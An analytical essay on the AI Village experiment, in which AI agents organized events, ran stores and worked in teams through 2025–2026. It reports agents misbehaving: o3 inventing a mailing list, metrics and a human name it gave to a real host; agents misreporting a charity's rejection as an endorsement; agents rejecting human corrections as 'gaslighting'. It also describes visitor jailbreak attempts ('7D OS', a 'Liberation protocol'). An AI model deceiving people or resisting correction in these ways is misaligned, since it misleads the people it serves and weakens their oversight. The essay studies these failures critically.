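AI Digest says it doesn't know why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some doesn't. The way the two items arrived may be part of the reason. o3 put its claim in the chat, where every agent would see it, and attached a task, which Sonnet could have carried out without judging whether the list was real. Gemini's image came by email, so a teammate had to open its mailbox, notice that the picture was good, and work out for itself that it belonged in the slides.

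Who followed up also mattered. Four agents kept bringing up the mailing list for days, but only Gemini could have done the same for the art, and Gemini was easily discouraged. The image would very likely have ended up on the first slide if o3 had told Sonnet to put it there.

### Finding a host

The organizers provided someone to livestream the event but told the agents to find a person to run it on site. Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and both said yes. Sonnet asked on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. Three people had now agreed to do one job. The duplication did not harm the event, and a spare host was worth having with only a day or two to go.

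*PRIMARY HOPE* is Schiavo's account from outside the project. She worked with Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights. She offered to help on 17 June, and 15 minutes later Sonnet emailed her the place, the time and an expected attendance of 20 to 25, which turned out to be accurate. When she didn't reply at once, the agents noted that she was their "PRIMARY HOPE" and discussed an urgent follow-up after 17 minutes. She then sent three emails within about an hour and got no answer, because the agents had stopped for the day.

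The slides reached her at 6:08 pm the next day, 22 minutes before she was supposed to be in the park. The QR code that came with them didn't work because, according to AI Digest, Opus had made it from the wrong file. Sonnet had also promised a "comprehensive facilitation guide", which never arrived.

Schiavo began reading the story at 7:05 pm. It follows Elian, who has a forbidden power in a future city, and the audience voted on Elian's choices at three points. After the first vote, the next part made no sense. Schiavo asked for help in the Village chat, and the agents edited the slides while the audience waited. AI Digest credits Opus with the fix, while Schiavo remembers Sonnet as the most helpful agent then. Both may have been working on it.

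She also puts attendance at about 25, but says most of those there were people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, and others interested in AI safety. One attendee told her of flying in from Austin. The turnout is therefore weaker evidence of the agents' success at publicity than it first seems, although Sonnet's tweet had brought in Schiavo. The pizza came from a nearby running group, which gave away its leftovers while the agents were failing to order some without a credit card.

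Schiavo agrees with the organizers about o3, calling it "a bit of a bossy boots". It insisted that it could phone her, or go to the park and read the story itself, and at one point it claimed to have a cell phone and to be called Olivia Zhao. Sonnet was the only agent that emailed her. She had preferred o3 for everyday use before the event, so her view doesn't simply reflect an earlier preference for Claude, though she had worked on an evaluation of Claude models and says she changed her mind partly because of "vibes". She saw only the last two days, so she can confirm how o3 behaved towards her but not how it affected the venue search.

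### Whether a Claude agent would have found a venue

The organizers suspect that the search would have gone "a lot better" with one of the Claude agents in charge, but nobody has rerun the project to test this.

There are good reasons to hold this view. Sonnet and Opus sent seven of the eight emails to venues. They also understood their situation better during the phone call episode, at least on that occasion. AI Digest's profile of Sonnet includes an undated post about the agent pressing "call" and expecting it to work with no sound in either direction. It seems almost certain that a leader that didn't make up a budget, a phone and a mailing list would have saved everybody time.

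But saving time would not necessarily have secured a room. The Claude agents were already doing most of the outreach, and their seven emails didn't produce a venue. Permits, prices and closing times would have been the same under any leader. Plausibly, o3's false assurances held the Claude agents back, and they would have written to many more places if they had known that nobody else was doing it. But the team might also have had no leader at all. The Claude agents received far more requests than they made, and Sonnet in particular rarely asked anyone for anything. If put in charge, it might have kept sending its own emails while the others did as they liked.

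The Claude agents were also unreliable about facts. Sonnet negotiated using a budget it hadn't checked, created the empty file and promised the host a guide that never came. Later in 2025, Tekofsky found Claude agents presenting a charity's rejection as an endorsement without help from o3. The agents held another event in 2026, and AI Digest's *Organise an event!* records 15 attendees. Newer models took part, however, so it can't show how Sonnet or Opus would have done o3's job.

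## What human visitors changed, April to August 2025

From April 2025, anyone watching the AI Village could type into the chat where the agents planned their work. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that nothing in the chat distinguished the organizers' messages from those of visitors, although the agents had remembered that he and his colleague Zak could fix things for them.

The agents rarely dismissed visitors. According to Binksmith, most of the people who kept writing regularly were helpful, partly because they found the agents likable. Others wanted a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, or inspired the agents to try to set up a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for sexual content. Tekofsky hints that the organizers had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned.

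### Suggested goals and plans

The suggestion to hold an event for 100 people had the largest effect. It came from Twitter, and Binksmith passed it to the agents along with several other ideas from there and the organizers' own considerations in choosing a goal. The agents combined some of these ideas with the story they wanted to write. Finding a venue gave them much more trouble than the story did, so an outsider's idea created most of the work the team had to divide. Without the event, o3 would have had much less to manage as "ops lead".

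During the venue search, a visitor suggested that venues might be mistaking the agents' emails for spam because the agents signed them with names like "Claude 3.7 Sonnet". The agents then gave themselves human names. Sonnet became Claude Sinclair and o3 became Olivia Zhao, and the others began calling o3 Olivia even among themselves. The new names didn't get them a venue. But o3's claim to Schiavo, the event's host, that it was called Olivia Zhao seems less strange given that it had adopted the name on a visitor's advice.

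A visitor's plan worked better in July, when the agents had two days off. According to AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), someone called ectocarpus suggested a tabletop role-playing game, and o3 volunteered to be the game master, who describes the world and decides what happens in it. o3 set up a story about AI agents breaking into a corporation, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played characters who completed the heist. This was one of o3's more successful turns in charge, perhaps because a game master is supposed to invent things.

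### Getting agents unstuck

Visitors were especially useful when an agent was stuck on something a person could see at a glance. AI Digest reports that the visitor who told the team about the Oakland library's online bookings had first offered to phone the library, ten minutes after Sonnet asked the organizers to call it. The agents kept trying to open phone accounts partly because they weren't sure a human would be there to help next time.

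The visitors' help didn't always last. On 11 June, none of the several sign-up forms the agents had made for the event worked for the public. o3 kept sharing incomplete addresses that led to error pages. After dozens of attempts, visitors taught the agents to paste links with Ctrl-V instead of typing them from memory. A week later, on the night of the event, o3 took more than an hour to paste a link into the chat, according to AI Digest.

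One visitor's remark made a big difference in the merchandise contest, which began on 26 June. Each agent had to set up an online store, and the one with the most profit would win. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* describes Opus spending more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that it believed was broken. On 30 June, a visitor called paleink explained that Opus's store name was too long. Opus shortened the name and made its first sale the same day. It won the contest with a profit of $126 from 24 orders.

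Opus might have found the problem by itself in the two weeks it had left. But Gemini, which struggled with its computer mostly after the visitors had gone, blamed bugs for days until Zak found that it was clicking in the wrong places. The contest's ranking therefore partly reflects which agents got help and when. Visitors were also customers, and one bought an extra-small T-shirt they couldn't wear because the agents hadn't noticed that they were offering most of their shirts in only one size.

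The Claude agents asked for this kind of help early. When Opus and Sonnet ran into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, they asked people in the chat to solve them, and viewers did. o3 kept looking for a toy airplane in a seemingly endless puzzle. AI Digest doesn't report whether o3 asked for help, so the Claude agents may just have been luckier. If o3 didn't ask, it missed a sensible division of labor with the visitors that the Claude agents had found.

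An agent could also get good advice and fail to use it. During the July holiday, o3 spent hours looking for a button to export its sales data, while someone in the chat kept insisting that the button was there. o3 concluded that the feature didn't exist and began writing a program to collect its own data.

### Distractions

During the first fundraiser, visitors got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make a version of the brick-breaking game Arkanoid, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos and Gemini to tutor someone in mathematics in Spanish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also briefly looked into the connection between effective altruism and EA Sports, a video game brand with the same initials. Each request took up one agent's time. The team probably lost the most when that agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it ran both the donation page and the only working social media campaign.

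Two agents spent time on a mascot for the event after a visitor suggested having one. Opus readily began designing a character called Kibo-chan, and Gemini made its own version with an image generator. The finished work included neither picture.

Another visitor suggested that the agents keep personal diaries, and o3 wrote entries in one. AI Digest considered this diversion neutral, because a diary could support an agent's long-term memory or distract it from the goal.

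Visitors could also change how an agent talked to the others. During the merchandise contest, a visitor suggested that Opus adopt the persona of a "dark overlord". For days Opus filled the chat with announcements about its rising empire, until Binksmith asked it to stop. A reader who saw only those messages would think Opus was the most domineering agent in the Village. Chat logs from the months with visitors can therefore mislead readers about a model's temperament unless they also check what people had just asked it to do.

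### The rotating leadership

After the event, the agents had a holiday from 19 to 25 June, and they still had to settle who should lead. After the split vote on o3, they surveyed people who had been to the event and asked, among other things, who should lead next. Binksmith recalls that o3 announced it had won this poll without looking at the responses. Sonnet checked them and found that people wanted the agents to take turns. AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that nine of the 13 responses favored rotation and the rest went to individual agents.

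So the demand for rotation came from humans. One of the agents may have put the option in the survey, but neither account reports this.

o3 then drew up the calendar. Sonnet would lead from 24 to 29 June, followed by Opus, Gemini and finally o3, in weekly turns. Having lost the vote, o3 accepted the result and went to the back of the line, though arranging everyone else's turns was still a coordinating job.

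There is little sign that anyone followed the calendar. Sonnet's term had covered only two working days when the merchandise contest began and turned the agents into competitors. On the second of those days, each agent proposed three small programs, and they voted for one that schedules meetings across time zones. Then a visitor called dripgrind pointed out that plenty of such tools already existed, and the agents decided to first ask potential users what they needed. Sonnet began drafting a survey, and Gemini offered to help.

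Sonnet may have been leading here, but it had also spent the spring starting on whatever needed doing. The decisions came from a vote and a visitor. AI Digest's accounts of the contest and the July holiday don't mention a leader for the week. By o3's calendar, Gemini's turn would have run from 7 to 13 July, and on 9 July it published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI".

### The "7D OS" framework

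During the June holiday, a visitor called UnusualSquirrel also urged the agents to organize their work with "7D OS", a framework with seven dimensions: Mind, Body, Memory, Voice, Spirit, Void and Center. o3 claimed that the team had been tracking its Mind, Body and Voice metrics since March, when the Village did not yet exist, and had improved its "velocity" by 18 percent. When people pressed o3, it admitted that the document with these metrics existed only in its private drafts, and Opus and Sonnet confirmed that they had never seen it.

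Three other visitors warned that the framework was an attempt to jailbreak the agents, or talk them out of following their rules. AI Digest's summary, written by a Claude model, also treats the framework as a jailbreak attempt, one that the agents narrowly escaped. But the summary doesn't show UnusualSquirrel asking them to break a rule, and the framework may have been a sincere, if odd, way to plan work. The more likely harm was that the agents would have spent their days filling in seven new categories, which o3 had already started doing with invented numbers.

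The agents dropped the framework once visitors told them they were off track, and o3's metrics seem to have lost credibility in about half an hour. The mailing list that o3 invented earlier that month had kept the whole team busy for four days. The metrics probably didn't last as long because someone challenged o3 before its teammates had copied the claim into their memories. Opus and Sonnet also reported what they had seen for themselves instead of helping to search for the document.

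### Squirrels, bears and liberation

On 27 June, the second day of the merchandise contest, Gemini was planning a design of a neural network blooming like a flower. Visitors then posted that squirrel merchandise was up 225 percent, that the president had subsidized Japanese bears by 35 percent, and that goldfish had surged by 9,872 percent. Some of the posts came from accounts named POTUS_live and SEC Squirrel. Within half an hour, Gemini had replaced the flower with a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. Its own account, AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, describes the change as "the only logical move". When the visitors moved on to goldfish, Gemini kept the bear.

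Accounts differ on whether the other agents believed this. According to AI Digest's machine-written summary, the agents generally believed the news, and Sonnet made an "AI VILLAGE SQUIRREL SQUAD" shirt. A human editor wrote in a caption in Gemini's account that only Gemini followed through on selling such merchandise. Both could be right if Sonnet designed a shirt but never sold it. Otherwise the caption deserves more trust, because the summary also says that Gemini never managed to list a product, while the organizers' final count includes four orders for Gemini.

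It isn't clear that the "bear market" joke hurt Gemini's results. Gemini finished last with a profit of $22, but it had lost far more time to its own misclicks than to the joke. The people who came up with the joke may even have been among those most likely to buy a bear shirt.

During the event project, visitors had also spread a "Liberation protocol". AI Digest also reports that the agents spent hours on GitHub repositories about "AI consciousness liberation" that visitors had posted, probably as part of the same effort. AI Digest doesn't explain what the material asked the agents to do or which agents read it. The people behind it may well have believed in it. As far as is known, it distracted the team as the cat videos had, but for longer.

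### Corrections that agents rejected

The agents accepted visitors' ideas more readily than some of their corrections. Kozobarich reports that agents once hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it didn't exist, they interpreted this as gaslighting, though their logs showed only that they had searched for it.

Kozobarich doesn't name the document or date the incident. The document could be the invented mailing list, but the search for that list took longer and ended with the agents accepting that the humans were right. If it was a different document, the dispute may have happened outside these months.

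An instance of Claude Opus 4.5 later celebrated the incident in a history of the Village, as the moment when agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Opus 4.5 was not in the Village while the chat was open to visitors, so if the dispute dates from then, it knew of the dispute only from records or other agents. The agents were wrong to resist the correction, but an agent that reads this history would conclude that they were right.

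Suggestions may have worked better because they gave an agent something to do. Being told that a document doesn't exist ends a task and contradicts the agent's own notes. But when dripgrind criticized the meeting scheduler, the agents could move straight to user research, and they had not yet done much work on the scheduler. This explanation fits the cases above, but there are only a handful of them.

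### Whether model families responded differently

Agents from all three families acted on visitors' requests. AI Digest's *GPT-4o's Story* describes GPT-4o as eager to assist with any request. According to AI Digest, o1 switched to Portuguese or Polish when people asked, and it apologized and went back to work when they told it to focus. o3 played an online Pokémon game with a visitor during the June holiday. Gemini gave mathematics lessons and followed the bear market, while Opus took a break to watch cat videos.

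There are more such stories about Claude agents than about the others, but this may not mean that they were the easiest to distract. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only agent there from the beginning, and the Village always had at least one Claude agent and usually two. Visitors may also have approached the Claude agents more often because they liked them. AI Digest's accounts are collections of anecdotes, with no count of how many requests each agent received or declined, and they may leave out requests that agents ignored because those make less interesting stories.

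The best evidence of an agent guarding its attention comes from Opus, whose memory at one point contained a running list of which visitors were helpful and which it should not trust. Binksmith says the agents stayed cooperative in the chat even while they quietly made notes like these, so an agent that seemed agreeable may have been disregarding some people. But Opus also designed the mascot and played the dark overlord, so its list can't have protected it very well. The evidence is too thin to say that any model family held to the goal better than another.

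### Closing the chat

The organizers give two different dates for the end of the open chat because they closed it twice. An editor's note in Gemini's account of the merchandise contest places the switch to agent-only chat during the contest. In his later description of the Village, Binksmith writes that all viewers could send messages from April to August 2025.

The chat probably first closed to visitors in early July, since they were still writing on 30 June, when paleink helped Opus with its store. The organizers wanted to see what strategies the agents would adopt, and how well they would carry them out, without human advice. On 16 July, after the contest had ended, Binksmith told the agents that the chat had "re-opened" and that they didn't need to follow visitors' instructions or suggestions.

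The date when the chat finally closed to visitors is less certain. In AI Digest's *Holiday*, which covers 13 to 15 August, the only humans who write in the chat are organizers, so visitors may already have been gone. Binksmith explains that the early agents needed hand-holding because they were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do. When more capable models could act independently, the organizers closed the chat to visitors so they could be confident that the agents had come up with any strategy themselves. He then qualifies this with "probably", since the agents still browse the internet and receive emails.

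The agents kept some contact with people. On 15 August, the organizers introduced a "human use" tool that let agents ask a person to do something. Gemini immediately used it to ask for a photo of someone's surroundings and got a picture of a garden. Three days later, the kickoff message in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) told the agents they could use the tool to play board games with viewers.

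This was a poor substitute for visitors like paleink, who had explained a mistake that Opus didn't know it was making, because an agent now had to notice that it needed help and describe the problem. That week, Gemini used a request to get help with a "scroll bug" in a game, but the game was working as intended, and more skills would have appeared if Gemini had kept playing.

The Village changed in two other ways the summer that visitors left. It went from running two hours a day to three on 18 July, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and xAI's Grok 4 joined the team on 18 August. If the agents worked together differently in the autumn, any of these changes could have been the reason.

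## Teams without visitors, July to December 2025

Once visitors could no longer write in the chat, the agents mostly prompted one another. The team had four agents until mid-August: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 then joined, bringing the total to seven. According to AI Digest's timeline, Opus 4 left on 8 September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 joined on 30 September, Claude Haiku 4.5 joined on 22 October and Grok 4 left a week later. In the last quarter of the year, about ten agents ran for four to five hours a day.

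o3 soon found itself a job. From 18 July, the agents had to design a benchmark, or set of test tasks, for open-ended work and then try it on themselves. Tekofsky reports that o3 put itself in charge of the tracking document and logged everyone's progress instead of doing the tasks. Its memory, as quoted by Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, gave its primary role as "Custodian" of the scoresheet. Opus 4 claimed to have completed 95 tests, but had often done only a small part of the work, such as writing a podcast script without recording the podcast. A scoresheet that relied on such claims would have been wrong however carefully o3 kept it.

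### The Global Data Mosaic

On 13 August, the organizers suggested that the agents think up uses for the coming "human use" tool. According to Kozobarich, Opus 4 proposed a global artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini reduced this to a scavenger hunt for humans. The agents then added buried time capsules, a story passed between continents, environmental measurements, surveys of public infrastructure, QR codes at each location, and a launch that would move through all 24 time zones. They called each other's ideas "brilliant" and "exceptionally well-conceived", and named the result the Global Data Mosaic.

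o3 built the paperwork. It immediately started a flowchart, and it planned an analytics dashboard, three datasets, automatic location codes and a way to submit data by email if the main route failed. Kozobarich says the plan got out of hand in five minutes. AI Digest's summary has it taking longer, with the agents spending hours on a simpler photo challenge before it became the environmental project the next day. It also credits o3, not Gemini, with the scavenger hunt. Neither account has any agent objecting to an addition.

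Kozobarich points out that each step made sense on its own. If people are going to send in measurements, you need somewhere to put them. An agent could add something with one friendly message, but would have had to contradict a teammate to cut anything. o3's flowchart probably made cuts even less likely, because it gave each new idea a place in an official-looking plan.

The agents then divided the work neatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet again handled Twitter and wrote documentation and data-processing code. Opus 4 built a monitoring dashboard, and Gemini tried to write some scripts. o3 made the online form for the public to submit data, so everyone else's work depended on o3's.

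Only o3 could open the form. On 14 August, the agents tested four links, probably because o3 kept copying the link for editing the form instead of the one for filling it in. The next day Zak found the right link, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could type in the fields. During the fundraiser, the agents had responded to files they couldn't open by making more of them. This time they left the form to o3, which avoided duplication but let one agent's mistake hold up the whole team. Two days before the planned launch, when the organizers announced the next goal, the agents were still waiting for a working form.

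o3 had also made a spreadsheet, the "environment matrix", that listed which browser each agent used. It spent almost all of the following week searching for this sheet instead of pursuing the new goal. Binksmith thought the sheet probably didn't exist. But Tekofsky reports that it did, and that o3 had forgotten to name the file. When the agents asked for help and the organizers couldn't find it either, the organizers suspected another hallucination and the agents suspected gaslighting.

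This is probably the dispute over a supposedly hallucinated document that Opus 4.5 later celebrated. If so, the document was real and the agents were right to resist the correction. The organizers' mistake was understandable after the invented mailing list, but it shows that o3's inventions also led people to disbelieve it when it was right.

### Copying in the games contest

The contest of 18 to 22 August was supposed to make the seven agents rivals. Each had to complete as many games as it could, and the agent that showed the most impressive skill would win. By Binksmith's count, they won no games at all. (AI Digest's machine-written summary names Opus 4.1 as the likely winner for finishing a game of Mahjong Solitaire. Binksmith found that it hadn't matched a single pair of tiles.)

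Agents announced in the chat which games they were playing, and others copied them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried chess, solitaire, sudoku and Minesweeper before it followed Opus 4 to 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles. Its best score was 3,076, slightly above Opus 4's 3,036. The game suited them because it has only four possible moves, and a player can get fairly far even by choosing moves at random.

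The organizers later reran the contest without letting the agents share information in the group chat. Tekofsky writes that the agents then stuck with whatever game they landed on first. She concludes that the copiers in the original contest scored higher totals than they would have playing alone. She gives no scores and doesn't say how many times the organizers reran it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

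The explanation is plausible, since an agent can learn something about a game from a teammate's announcement without trying it. But an agent can also copy a bad choice. Grok 4 briefly followed GPT-5 to Minesweeper, which GPT-5 had picked within a minute and played for much of the week with moves that were probably no better than random. The chat also didn't lead every agent to change games sensibly. GPT-5 stayed with Minesweeper, while Gemini tried more than 19 games and abandoned most of them because it mistook its own errors for bugs.

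Nobody assigned games in the original contest, so any gain came from shared information rather than leadership. The sharing also weakened the competition, as several agents ended up playing the same game. In Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, an interview from early 2026, Tekofsky says agents struggle to compete because they keep helping each other or giving each other the answers.

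She gives the example of o3, which didn't have a store for the first few days of the earlier merchandise contest and helped its rivals instead. Its help was so poor that it would have been effective as sabotage, though she thinks o3 was probably trying to help.

### The self-chosen debate teams

At the start of September, the organizers told the seven agents to form two teams and debate while one agent judged, and to choose their teammates wisely. The agents used the Asian Parliamentary format, which has three speakers on each side, so six could debate and one could judge.

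AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* doesn't list the teams or describe how the agents chose them, but its quotations indicate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were probably teammates. Sonnet opened the first debate by arguing for a pause in developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. o3 calculated that a 5 percent risk of extinction meant 400 million expected deaths, and the same figure appears in a speech by the Deputy Prime Minister, the second speaker on Sonnet's side.

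So Sonnet and o3 were almost certainly teammates in that debate, which means the three Claude agents didn't form their own team, although there were exactly enough of them to do so. Sonnet and o3 may have just claimed the first two free seats, so the pairing doesn't show that either picked the other for its skill.

o3 won the most debates, according to Tekofsky, in *The AI Village in Numbers*. The agents judged the debates themselves, and the side opposing the motion won seven of the ten, so a speaker's record may have depended partly on which side it was on. It also depended on turning up. Agents kept forfeiting speeches because they missed a 30-second limit or were still busy preparing on their computers. Still, o3 had also reliably won games of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, that other people ran with AI players. Its persuasiveness was probably real, even if the debates didn't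 measure it well.

By the last two days, the agents had mostly stopped debating and were documenting bugs instead. Binksmith had already told them that nearly all the bugs they reported were their own misclicks or misunderstandings. Opus 4.1 then supported his point by noting that the agents couldn't reproduce 48 percent of the bugs they had tested, but they kept documenting bugs. Gemini was the most determined and kept trying to file a report on the "State of the Platform". According to Tekofsky, Gemini had convinced the whole Village by late August that the computers were malfunctioning.

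### A website for Grok 4

The agents spent the week of 6 October on goals they chose themselves. The organizers had told them they could work alone. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes work on generative art, a news digest and a bot for NASA pictures, among other projects. The following week, each agent had to build a personal website.

Five of the seven agents put their sites online by themselves, but Grok 4 couldn't. AI Digest's *Each agent* describes Grok 4 failing to open a terminal, getting stuck on a CAPTCHA and then struggling to write an email asking for help. Since its arrival, Grok 4 had had trouble formatting its tool calls correctly, so better advice would probably not have been enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet eventually built the whole site and published it for Grok 4.

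Sonnet's help was more useful than most of the help agents gave each other that year, because it delivered a finished website that needed no further work from Grok 4. But the site must have shown little of Grok 4's own abilities or tastes, which a personal website is meant to show. AI Digest doesn't say whether Grok 4 asked for help or Sonnet offered it. Either way, Sonnet took over a teammate's job rather than coordinating, since it gave Grok 4 no work to do.

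That week Gemini also proposed that the Village share work through Git, a system for tracking changes to code. The other agents all agreed. Gemini then spent much of two days trying to format the Google Doc for the proposal and asked for three human helpers, one after another. A week later, the agents were still sharing code by pasting it into the chat.

### Building and promoting the poverty screener

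On 20 October, the organizers asked the agents to reduce global poverty. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) shows two OpenAI agents setting up separate places to coordinate the work within hours. o3 made a strategy document, and GPT-5 made a "Poverty Action Hub" with a spreadsheet of government benefits in several countries. The team decided to build a screener, a website that tells people which benefits they may be entitled to.

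The agents divided the work on the first version sensibly. o3 wrote the core of the program, Claude 3.7 Sonnet designed its appearance, and Haiku 4.5 wrote the eligibility rules for 12 benefit programs. They had more trouble putting the parts together. Agents shared code through links that expired, and some downloaded the resulting error pages, thinking they were code. o3 got a version online on the first Friday, but its link to a document about Brazil was broken, and several agents spent the rest of the day checking the same broken page.

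Binksmith then suggested that they "divide and conquer" instead of all debugging one problem. o3 took the Brazilian document, and GPT-5 took over publishing the site. Working alone, Opus 4.1 built another screener that covered six countries and at least 15 programs.

Opus 4.1's version worked, and that was the one the team promoted. It repeated much of what three agents had already built, but Opus 4.1 didn't have to wait for anyone's files, which had been the main difficulty with the joint version.

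The agents first planned for Grok 4 to promote the screener on Reddit. They prepared tracking links, a coordination spreadsheet and a template for each forum. A network block stopped Grok 4, so it asked for a human helper, but none came. The next day, Haiku 4.5, Gemini and Opus 4.1 each tried Reddit and met the same block. GPT-4o had also met it in April but was no longer there to tell the others.

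Gemini ended the Reddit campaign by telling the other agents to email charities and other non-profits instead. It cited the "sunk cost trap", an idea from a week when the agents had given each other therapy. The others switched at once, so this was emergent leadership. However, Gemini could contribute little to the email campaign because it spent the rest of that day trying to get into its own email.

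The Claude agents did most of the emailing. Sonnet 4.5 drafted messages to the highest-priority organizations and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote templates for the next group, while Opus 4.1 looked for further recipients. By the end of the day, the team had written to more than 50 organizations. The split didn't fully prevent overlap, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 later received separate rejections from two people at the charity Heifer International.

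Sonnet 4.5 told the chat that Heifer had declined the screener but also "validated" it. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received, and its memory recorded both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim. Yet it wrote to others that Heifer was using the tool around the world. One of Sonnet 4.5's emails credited Heifer with testing how fast the page loaded, which o3 had done. In the event project, the Claude agents had deferred to an OpenAI agent's claim, but here one Claude agent misled the others, and Opus 4.1 deferred to it despite having better evidence.

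The agents sent too few emails, and in too uneven numbers, to support a fair comparison of the families' honesty. GPT-5's seven emails also contained false endorsements, while Gemini's seven were accurate and o3 sent none. The four Claude agents attempted about 300 emails across this project and the next one, in which the agents built a puzzle game, but most of the addresses were ones they had invented. When the Claude agents promoted the game, their claims usually became inaccurate after five to ten emails, and Gemini may have stopped before that point.

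On the last day of the project, o3 needed to add two spaces to a configuration file on GitHub. It couldn't save the change, and the six access tokens it generated didn't work. Opus 4.1 made the same correction on its own machine but couldn't upload it, and GPT-5 tried to log in without a password. Other agents kept checking whether the correction had gone through. The agents called one of these efforts a "Chaotic Swarm". Nobody fixed the file before the deadline, and there is no sign that the screener reached anyone who needed it.

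### The organizers' verdict on the families

Tekofsky's review of 2025, which covers 16 goals and 19 models, concludes that Claude agents led on nearly every goal. OpenAI agents were prone to disregarding goals and distracting others, and GPT-5 and o3 were "notorious" for working on spreadsheets instead. Gemini agents had the most surprising failures and tended to assume that working systems were broken.

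"Led" here mostly means that Claude agents got the best results, which an agent can do without directing others. Tekofsky's examples are Claude 3.7 Sonnet raising most of the money for charity and Opus 4 winning the merchandise and games contests. The games win was a matter of judgment, based largely on one completed word puzzle and a decent score in 2048.

The composition of the Village also favored the Claude family. Two of the four agents in the merchandise contest were Claude models, as were three of the seven in the games contest. If all agents had been equally good, a Claude agent would have won these contests about half the time. Claude agents won nearly every goal, which is well above half, so the pattern probably reflects a real difference in ability, but a smaller one than the list of victories suggests.

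Tekofsky counts only two goals that other models clearly won. o3 won the debates, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won a chess tournament late in the year by using Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. The only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves, so DeepSeek's victory is weak evidence of how well it plays.

o3 and Gemini directed other agents, while the Claude agents mostly did the work. o3 repeatedly claimed to own whatever the team needed, once including a Typeform survey account that belonged to Opus. Tekofsky says the other agents didn't insist on being the central coordinator in this way. Gemini redirected the whole poverty campaign with one message.

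The verdict on OpenAI agents is based largely on o3. GPT-5 spent a day and a half of the five-day games contest writing and sharing a scoresheet with little in it. But in the poverty project, it took responsibility for publishing the site, which was part of the goal. o3 also wrote useful code for that project instead of working only on spreadsheets.

The organizers removed o3 because it had spent months spreading hallucinated information. They don't give a date, but o3 was still active in late November. Newer and more capable models were joining at around the same time, so comparing the team before and after the removal wouldn't reliably show how much o3 had held the others back.

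GPT-5.2, one of those newcomers, had not abandoned goals for spreadsheets or invented resources by the time of the review. Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without the distress Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown. But when its computer was slow during the chess tournament, it decided that a tired human was pressing the buttons and used the human use tool to request a person so that they could make themselves a coffee.

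Both models had been in the Village for only weeks, and o3's worst habits had taken time to show. But their behavior suggests that the earlier models in a family are a poor guide to how the next one will behave. In the Thing of Things interview, Tekofsky describes successive Claude models as very similar in personality and the GPT models as "all over the place". Even so, the Claude models varied in how much they got done. In the chess tournament, Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight.

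Agents other than Gemini also tended to blame broken systems. Opus 4.1 abandoned three sudoku puzzles in a row as unsolvable, apparently without considering that it had put numbers in the wrong places. The others may have caught the habit from Gemini, as Tekofsky suggests, or may already have had it. An agent that can't tell a misclick from a bug has some reason to believe a teammate that frequently reports bugs.

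### One agent against the whole Village

The organizers also gave some of the Village's goals to agents working alone. Tekofsky reports that these agents were typically "similarly effective to the whole village". If this is right, the other agents added little or nothing on balance.

This could happen in at least two ways. The strongest agent may do nearly all the useful work in either setting, while its teammates produce documents that nobody reads. Or the teammates may contribute a good deal, but the team may lose just as much to failed handovers and shared mistakes. Every agent, for example, spent more than eight hours on the mailing list that o3 invented. The first explanation would mean that the extra agents weren't capable enough to help, while under the second, better coordination of the same agents could make the team worth having.

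The screener fits both explanations. Opus 4.1 built a working version alone after three agents had struggled to assemble one together. But those agents had written usable parts, so the team lost at least some of its effort in combining them.

Tekofsky gives this result one sentence, without naming the models or goals or saying how she measured effectiveness. Its meaning depends on which agent worked alone and on the goal. A solo Claude Opus matching the Village would show that weaker teammates don't add much to a strong agent, whereas a solo Gemini 2.5 Pro doing so would suggest that the team was wasting the abilities of its best members. The team had no effect on global poverty, for instance, so a single agent could easily match its results on that goal.

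The games rerun seems to show the opposite, since agents did better when they could see what others were doing. The two results are compatible if the benefit depends on what agents have to pass to each other. In the games contest, an agent could learn of a teammate's discovery from one message, then use it while playing the whole game alone. The screener and the data form were much harder to share because agents had to exchange files and links that kept breaking.

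## Elected and fine-tuned leaders, January to June 2026

During 2025, agents led the Village by claiming a role or by sending more requests than anyone else. o3's calendar of weekly leaders had little visible effect. In 2026, the organizers twice made leadership part of the goal. In January, the agents elected a leader from among themselves, and in June, the agents in #best spent a week under a leader they had trained.

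The elected leader could choose only the week's goal, while the trained leader could also decide how the team would work. The organizers told the other agents in the room to follow the trained leader's instructions.

### A tie and a runoff

Binksmith announced the election on Monday, 5 January. According to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, several Claude and Gemini agents immediately proposed voting procedures and platforms for candidates, while GPT-5 drew up a timetable and a ballot on Google Forms. The form never appeared. The agents waited past the 10:35 deadline and began voting in the chat at 11:25.

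AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, a profile of DeepSeek-V3.2, describes a similar case in a forecasting project. DeepSeek wrote programs that would start within five seconds of GPT-5 posting the address of a tracker, but GPT-5 never posted it. In the election, by contrast, the agents gave up waiting after 50 minutes, and their replacement didn't depend on anyone sharing a file.

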